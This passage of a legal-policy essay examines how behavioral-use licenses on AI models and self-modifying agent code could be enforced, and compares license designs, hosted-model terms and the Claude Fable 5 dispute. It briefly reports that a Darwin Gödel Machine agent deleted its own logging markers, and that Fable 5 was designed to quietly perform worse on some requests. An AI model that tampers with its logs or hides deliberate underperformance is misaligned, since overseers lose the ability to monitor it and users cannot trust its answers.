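This makes the lack of court cases over behavioral-use clauses easier to interpret. AI companies are willing to enforce their rights when their business is at stake and they can do so cheaply with a takedown notice. They can't use takedown notices against most forbidden uses, because those uses involve no unlawful public copy to remove.

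### Why nobody seems to have sued

The explanation most favorable to the licenses is that people comply with them. The breaches above show that not everyone does, but they don't show how common compliance is. A company that reads a clause and drops a planned feature leaves no record, so outsiders can't distinguish a clause that deterred someone from one that nobody considered.

The lack of lawsuits can't settle whether users follow these clauses, because few lawsuits would be likely either way. McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 78,000 RAIL-licensed models. Suppose, as a guess, that users of one model in a hundred break its terms, the licensor learns of one breach in twenty, and one known breach in fifty leads to a lawsuit. That would mean 780 breaches, 39 known breaches and 0.78 expected lawsuits, leaving about a 46% chance of no lawsuit. If users of only one model in a thousand broke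 the terms, that chance would be about 92%. The absence of lawsuits therefore only doubles the odds of the lower breach rate relative to the higher one.

Time is also a factor, since model licenses with use restrictions have existed only since 2022. The Free Software Foundation published version 2 of the GPL in 1991, but a German court first enforced it in 2004, and the first US lawsuit over it came in 2007. The foundation's lawyer, Eben Moglen, wrote in 2001 that he had enforced the license dozens of times without going to court. Some model licensors may also be sending letters that nobody hears about, though breaches of use restrictions are probably harder to detect. Moglen was enforcing duties on people who distributed software, and he could buy and examine their products.

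Undetected breaches certainly explain some of the lack of lawsuits, but they don't explain why Meta hasn't sued over ChatBIT. Neither does the cost of a lawsuit, which would stop a volunteer project but not Meta. A better explanation is that a large company would gain nothing by suing, since it has lost no sale and a lawsuit would advertise that its model had been misused.

Licensors who could afford to sue may hold back mainly because they fear losing. An untested clause still worries corporate lawyers. If a court held that a behavioral-use clause was an unenforceable promise, as the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about game bots suggests it might, the licensor would lose that deterrent against every user, and so would other licensors who use the same standard wording. Even a licensor with a strong case against one user could sensibly decide not to sue.

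Some licensors may never have planned to enforce their use restrictions. For BigScience, a temporary collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, the list of forbidden uses may have been mainly a public statement of what the model was for, and may also have made it easier to agree on releasing it. This is compatible with the RAIL Initiative's position that the restrictions deter people without active enforcement.

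Different evidence would separate these explanations:

- **Compliance.** Researchers could compare public applications built on similar models with and without use restrictions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released a month apart under different terms, are a possible pair, though people chose them for different tasks. If forbidden uses were equally common with both, the clauses would be doing little.
- **Undetected breach.** Someone could search GitHub for forbidden uses, as Jewitt and colleagues searched for mismatched licenses, and send the results to the licensors. Licensors who then did nothing would have had some other reason for not acting.
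- **Cost or lack of loss.** Licensors could publish how many letters they have sent and how recipients responded. Many successful letters and no lawsuits would suggest that the licenses work roughly as the GPL did in the 1990s.
- **Fear of losing.** The telling cases would be those where a recipient's lawyer replied that the clause was unenforceable and the licensor let the matter drop.
- **A public statement.** Copyright registrations, which a US developer needs before suing for infringement, are public. A licensor that never registered, never named an address for reports and never recorded who owned the code was probably not planning to sue.

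The last check is the easiest, and anyone could do it now for the few agent projects with use restrictions.

The law may also give some licensors a reason to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley mention the California AI Transparency Act, which makes large providers of generative AI require their licensees to keep the system's ability to mark AI-generated content. Providers must also revoke the license of anyone they know has removed it, and they risk a penalty themselves if they don't enforce these terms. The act doesn't concern self-improvement.

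### What the uncertainty does to cautious companies

Alexi's experience shows how an unresolved license dispute can hurt a company. Its supply of new court decisions stopped in December 2025, its emergency motion failed, and seven months later it was still waiting for a judge to decide what "internal research" meant. It also alleges that Fastcase's founder told companies interested in buying Alexi that they wouldn't get the data. If that's true, the dispute lowered the company's value before any court had found a breach.

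A company choosing agent code will try to avoid that position. If its lawyers see a 1% chance of a dispute that would cost $1 million, the expected cost is $10,000. That is more than it would cost to switch to a similar agent under the MIT license if the company hasn't built anything yet. With a large model, switching often costs more than the expected dispute because there may be no good substitute, which would help explain why use restrictions have spread among models but not among programs.

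A company that has already built a product on restricted code can't leave as easily, so it will probably interpret the clause more strictly than a court would. For example, if the license forbids "unsafe self-modification" without making clear what that covers, the company might turn off every feature that lets the agent change its own prompts, including harmless overnight tuning. The licensor would get more restraint than the clause requires, but from a user who was unlikely to run a dangerous experiment.

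Legal uncertainty deters careful companies from using the code but doesn't affect people who don't consult lawyers, so careless users make up a larger share of its users. A ruling could change this even if the licensor lost, because companies could then use the code without worrying and licensors would know which wording had failed. LawNext expects the Fastcase decision to have a similar effect on data licenses, since a win for Alexi would show licensors that they need to state clearly what they want to forbid.

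## Which license designs would restrain more?

A licensor who publishes agent code under an ordinary use-restricted license usually can't see private runs, often can't identify the user and can rarely show a loss. Clearer wording solves none of these problems, but each of the five designs below addresses some of them.

| Design | Whom it reaches best | Cost in openness | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
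| Publish safety logs with any modified version | University groups and others who publish | Small | Partly, in the ImpACT licenses |
| Sign an agreement before getting the code | Companies and universities | Large, because users can't pass the code on | Yes, for models |
| One steward enforces for many authors | Companies that ship products | Authors give up some control | Yes, for the GPL |
| Arbitration, or claims by outsiders | Companies with assets, including foreign ones | Little beyond the use restriction itself | On paper, in the Hippocratic License |
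| Tools that track use | Anyone who publishes code | None, unless the agent reports on its user | Mostly a proposal |

### Publishing the logs with the code

A developer could leave private use unrestricted and attach a duty only to distribution. The license might let people publish a modified agent "provided that" they also publish the logs of any run in which an AI system made the changes. This resembles the GPL's duty to supply source code. It also suits a copyright claim, because distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights. If someone posts the agent without its logs, the developer can use a takedown notice to have the public copy removed.

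The logs would be useful, since reading the stored changes allowed the Darwin Gödel Machine team to catch the agent that deleted its logging markers. Publishing them is also feasible, since Zhang and colleagues' repository links to all the model output logs from the experiments in their paper.

The license would have to specify what the logs contain, such as every code change, every score and the sandbox settings, and it should require a logging program that the agent can't edit. Publishers would need permission to remove access keys and personal data, and that permission would make it easier to hide other things. Someone could also publish the log of one clean run and leave out five that went badly.

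University groups and hobbyists who share their results would have to comply. A company that improved the agent in-house would not, even if it sold online access to the result, unless the license treated hosting as distribution. An individual who ran the loop for a month and shared nothing would not have to comply either. The logs would also appear only after the experiment, so they would do more to help others learn from a dangerous run than to prevent it.

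This design has a fair chance of meeting the OSD because it doesn't restrict any field of use. The OSI has approved a license with a broader duty, the Reciprocal Public License, which requires businesses to publish even modified code that they use only internally. The Free Software Foundation considers that license nonfree, partly for this reason. The license exempts research and personal use, so it wouldn't bind most of the universities and hobbyists that run self-improvement experiments.

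The Allen Institute's ImpACT licenses come closest to this design. They introduced a "Derivative Impact Report", a form in which people who build on a model or dataset describe the new version and its intended uses. Of the seven licenses that McDuff and colleagues compared in 2024, only the ImpACT family varied its distribution conditions with the artifact's risk, adding conditions in its medium-risk and high-risk versions.

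### Signing before downloading

A developer could instead give the code only to named people who sign an agreement. This would settle whether the user accepted the terms and whom to sue. The agreement could also include duties that would look odd in a public license file, such as reporting accidents, letting the developer inspect logs or paying a fixed sum for each breach. US courts enforce a fixed sum if it reasonably estimates a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. A developer who gives the code away would still have to explain what loss the sum represents.

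The agreement would have to forbid redistribution, because otherwise the first person to sign could lawfully post a copy for everyone. That rules out public forks and OpenRAIL licenses, which allow redistribution. For example, users had to fill in a form to download Meta's later Llama models from Hugging Face, but the license allowed redistribution, and other users soon posted copies that required no form.

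Even a strict agreement can fail, as Meta found when its first LLaMA model leaked within about a week of its release. People who download a leaked copy haven't signed anything, so the developer has only a copyright claim against them. That claim would be stronger for human-written agent code than for model weights, which may not be protected by copyright.

A developer could also publish the agent and restrict only the part that runs the self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine repository already keeps the starting agent and the program that runs the evolutionary loop in separate files. But the loop is the easiest part to rewrite, since the paper describes it step by step. Signed access would work better for a large evolved agent that took months to produce. It would mainly restrain companies and universities, and many of them would choose an agent they could download without a form.

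### One steward for many authors

Free software organizations have long dealt with scattered ownership. The Free Software Foundation asks contributors to many GNU programs to transfer their copyright to it, and promises in return to keep the code free. In 2008 it sued Cisco over GNU programs in the company's Linksys products. They settled the next year, and Cisco agreed to make a donation and appoint someone to oversee compliance at Linksys. The Software Freedom Conservancy also enforces the GPL on behalf of some Linux developers.

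A steward for use-restricted agent code could register copyrights early, pay lawyers and answer questions after the original developer lost interest. It could also grant exceptions, such as written permission for a safety study that the sample clause forbids, after reviewing the study's plan.

US law limits how the steward can get its authority. In *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner can't transfer only the right to sue. Authors would have to give the steward at least one of their exclusive rights, such as the right to make modified versions, and some would refuse. GCC, the GNU compiler project, stopped requiring copyright transfers in 2021.

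Companies would also worry about how the steward used its power. Patrick McHardy, a Linux developer, pursued many companies in Germany over GPL violations, and critics accused him of doing it for money. Colleagues on his part of the project suspended him in 2016. Behavioral-use clauses are vaguer than the GPL, so an aggressive enforcer could do more damage with them. A steward for agent code could adopt the principles published by the two free software organizations, which put compliance ahead of money and treat lawsuits as a last resort.

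No organization seems to enforce use-restricted licenses on behalf of licensors. The RAIL Initiative writes standard clauses but leaves enforcement to each licensor. A steward that took on enforcement would have the most leverage over companies, but it would have trouble finding breaches, because experiments on a company's internal machines don't show up in the products it sells.

### Arbitration and claims by outsiders

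Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, which is not open source because it restricts use, has two unusual provisions meant to make its terms enforceable. Disputes go to arbitration under the 2019 Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, and some people harmed by a violation can bring claims themselves.

Arbitration is most useful against foreign companies. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention, whereas no similar treaty makes them enforce a US copyright judgment. A US developer could therefore win an award against a Chinese or Brazilian company and ask a court there to enforce it. But arbitration requires an agreement, so a user who never opened the license file could object, as in a contract lawsuit, that they never agreed. The parties also have to pay the arbitrators, which makes arbitration a poor way to pursue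 a hobbyist.

Letting people other than the licensor sue could help with detection. The people who know about an unsafe run are often employees or students in the lab, and a license could let them sue or report the run to a named safety organization that has the right to sue. These claimants usually wouldn't have suffered the injury that federal courts require, so they would have to use arbitration or a state court with looser rules.

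The same right would worry cautious companies. A lawyer who already dislikes one unknown licensor will dislike an unlimited number of unknown claimants even more. No arbitration under the Hippocratic License seems to have become public. This design would add legal risk for companies that adopt the code but would not restrain an anonymous user whom nobody has noticed.

### Tools that track use

In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues argued that developers urgently need new tools to track who adopts behavioral-use clauses and whether users follow them. Tracking adoption is fairly easy. GitHub has a code search, Hugging Face lists license categories, and standard wording makes license texts easier to find. The online generator gives each license a unique identifier and records its template version. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues also proposed a scanner that would check a project's dependencies and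 show the developer which use restrictions apply.

Tracking compliance is much harder, and McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for it as "severely lacking". Open source projects rely on automated code scanners, manual reviews and community reports. A scanner can find a copy of restricted code, but it can't easily tell what someone does with it. The 2025 paper suggests public forums for complaints, similar to a question-and-answer site for open source licensing. For models, it also suggests fingerprinting, which adds a hidden trait that identifies copies, and watermarking, which puts a detectable pattern in the output.

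Neither method works as well for agent code, because people can read and edit a program. A developer could put the license identifier in the agent's prompts, so that it appeared in every request to a hosted model. A willing model provider could then count those requests. But users, or an agent that edits its own prompts, could delete the identifier. Requiring users to keep it would raise privacy concerns and make the license less open.

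A scanner of public code would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 public projects use an agent and 1% of them show evidence of a forbidden experiment. A scanner that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would report 90 real violations and 495 false ones. At 20 minutes each, checking all 585 would take 195 hours. A company or a steward could spend that much time, but an independent developer probably couldn't.

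The paper doesn't test a tool for tracking compliance, so its proposals are mostly untried. Scanning would reach hobbyists and university groups who publish their work, without making the code less open, but it wouldn't detect private runs by companies or individuals. McDuff and colleagues also mention that, without good tracking, developers may prefer to make the model itself perform badly on forbidden tasks. The company that hosts a model can do this more easily than the developer of an agent.

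### The terms of the hosted model

The setup instructions for the Darwin Gödel Machine include adding OpenAI and Anthropic access keys, so anyone who follows them has to accept both companies' terms, regardless of the code's license.

Anthropic and OpenAI can stop a customer without suing. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let it suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking its rules. It only has to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and it isn't liable for the customer's losses. Customers also have to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement gives it similar powers to suspend access.

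A provider could stop a two-week experiment on its second day, which would be nearly impossible for a licensor. It could also stop an anonymous user without learning who they are, and it can update its rules for every customer at once. Anthropic's changes normally take effect 30 days after it posts them, while the license in a downloaded copy of an agent never changes.

But both companies' terms on building AI are about competition. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. OpenAI's agreement forbids using a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* spelled out the exceptions. Customers could develop models that sort or classify data, if they kept those models private, and could fine-tune OpenAI's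 own models through its service.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates OpenAI's agreement to December 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms to June 2025. In May 2026 it recorded only a change to the page header of OpenAI's agreement. The ban on competing models has been stable across versions of OpenAI's business terms, and OpenAI's terms for individual users include a similar ban.

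None of these restrictions mentions agents that edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't train a model, so OpenAI's clause probably doesn't cover it. Anthropic's clause also covers products, and Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code. A startup that used Claude to evolve a rival coding agent could break the clause even if a person approved every change. A university group that ran the same loop without reading any changes, and never offered the agent as a product, probably wouldn't break it.

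OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which cover particular features, come closest to imposing a duty of supervision. People who use OpenAI's own agents must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing the agents' actions. This requirement probably doesn't apply to someone else's agent code that calls an OpenAI model. The same terms forbid customers from modifying software that OpenAI gives them to install, except where an open source license allows it. An agent that edited such software while running on it would break this rule, but the rule protects OpenAI's code and is unrelated to safety.

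A model provider could easily add a clause like the sample one, requiring a person to approve each change before the new version runs. The clause would apply to every customer, whichever agent they used, and the agent code could stay under the MIT license. Enforcement would be harder because the provider sees only the requests. A request to improve a file editor looks much the same whether the editor belongs to a customer's product or to the agent making the request.

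### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce its ban on competing models through the model itself. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic said the model would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as those about systems for training new models or the design of AI chips. Anthropic would do this by changing the model's prompts or internal workings, without telling users.

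Anthropic pointed out that its terms already banned developing competing models. It also wanted technical enforcement because otherwise the people most willing to break the terms would benefit most. Licensors of agent code have the same problem, but they don't control anything the user depends on.

Researchers mostly objected to the secrecy. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called the approach "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect thought the approach implied that only Anthropic could be trusted to do AI research. Ready, who trains small models for his own travel app, pointed out that customers who got a bad answer would no longer know whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had limited it. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect 0.03% of developers, but Ready argued that ordinary software companies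 increasingly train models too.

Anthropic apologized late the next day but kept the restriction. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company decided to openly switch users who ask for this kind of help to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds that the model might also refuse, and that users would see a notice in either case.

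*Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the policy as an attempt to keep out Chinese AI labs and reports that its fiercest criticism came from Western researchers. Automated enforcement can also affect people uninvolved in the banned activity. For example, Fable 5's broader safety filters switched an Understanding AI writer to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?"

The restriction was aimed at training models, so it would probably not affect a Darwin Gödel Machine run that only edits Python tools, but it might affect an agent that helps train its successor. Still, the dispute shows that a provider can impose a rule on self-improvement within days and change it just as quickly, without a court or any outside review.

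### Agents that run on open weights

A provider cannot control an agent that runs on open weights on the user's own machine. After the download, nobody else receives the requests, and there is no account to close. Switching models is also easy, as the earlier results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show.

The licenses on model weights often don't restrict use either. McDuff and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as prominent families without behavioral-use clauses. DeepSeek's R1 also lacks them. Someone could combine any of these models with an MIT-licensed agent and face no private restriction on self-modification.

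Large open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users would rent it. A company that hosts open-weight models can close a customer's account, but the customer can find another host with the same weights. A company that only rents out machines usually knows much less about what its customers run. The terms of hosted models would therefore matter most for experiments that need a capability no open-weight model has, and would matter less as open-weight models improved.

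### The best case for ordinary RAIL terms

Defenders of ordinary RAIL terms could accept all these limits and still argue that the licenses are worthwhile. Their strongest argument is that even if the licensor never detects a violation, the terms set norms for what responsible developers do, and companies with lawyers follow them without a lawsuit.

There is good evidence that companies take terms seriously. IBM's lawyers asked for an exception to a one-sentence ban on using software for evil. Google bars employees from using AGPL code, mainly because of what the license could require it to publish. In a more recent case, The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 internally because of its data retention terms and left it out of the model menu in its employees' version of GitHub Copilot. Anthropic stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and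 for up to two years if it flags a violation.

IBM asked for permission, and Google and Microsoft avoided the product. None of them kept using the product by changing their behavior to suit the licensor. Avoiding a product could still restrain a company that had no good substitute, as with some large models. But a company that avoids a restricted agent can run the same experiment on an MIT-licensed one, so the license doesn't make the experiment safer.

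The evidence for norm-setting is mostly about the people who write and choose licenses. McDuff and colleagues see a community consensus forming around the kinds of clauses developers need, and users of the online generator made more than 300 licenses after little publicity. This evidence somewhat overstates the agreement, because the generator adds ten clauses to every license and drafters copy from one another. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released projects under such licenses, one of whom spoke of a "need for people to think about how to use [models] responsibly". The interviews explain why developers adopt the terms, but the researchers didn't interview users whose plans the terms had changed.

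There is no consensus on self-improvement yet for a license to reinforce, since none of the generator's clauses mentions it. A clause in a popular agent's license could help create one. Every full fork would carry the same requirement for a sandbox or human review, and a student or employee could point to it when a supervisor wanted to skip that step. A README warning already does some of this, but ignoring a license is harder to justify to a university or a company's lawyers.

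A norm like this depends on people believing that others follow it. McDuff and colleagues worry that, without tools to track compliance, people could become more cynical about the licenses and violate them more often. Their warning weakens the claim that RAIL terms can work without detection, at least over the long run.
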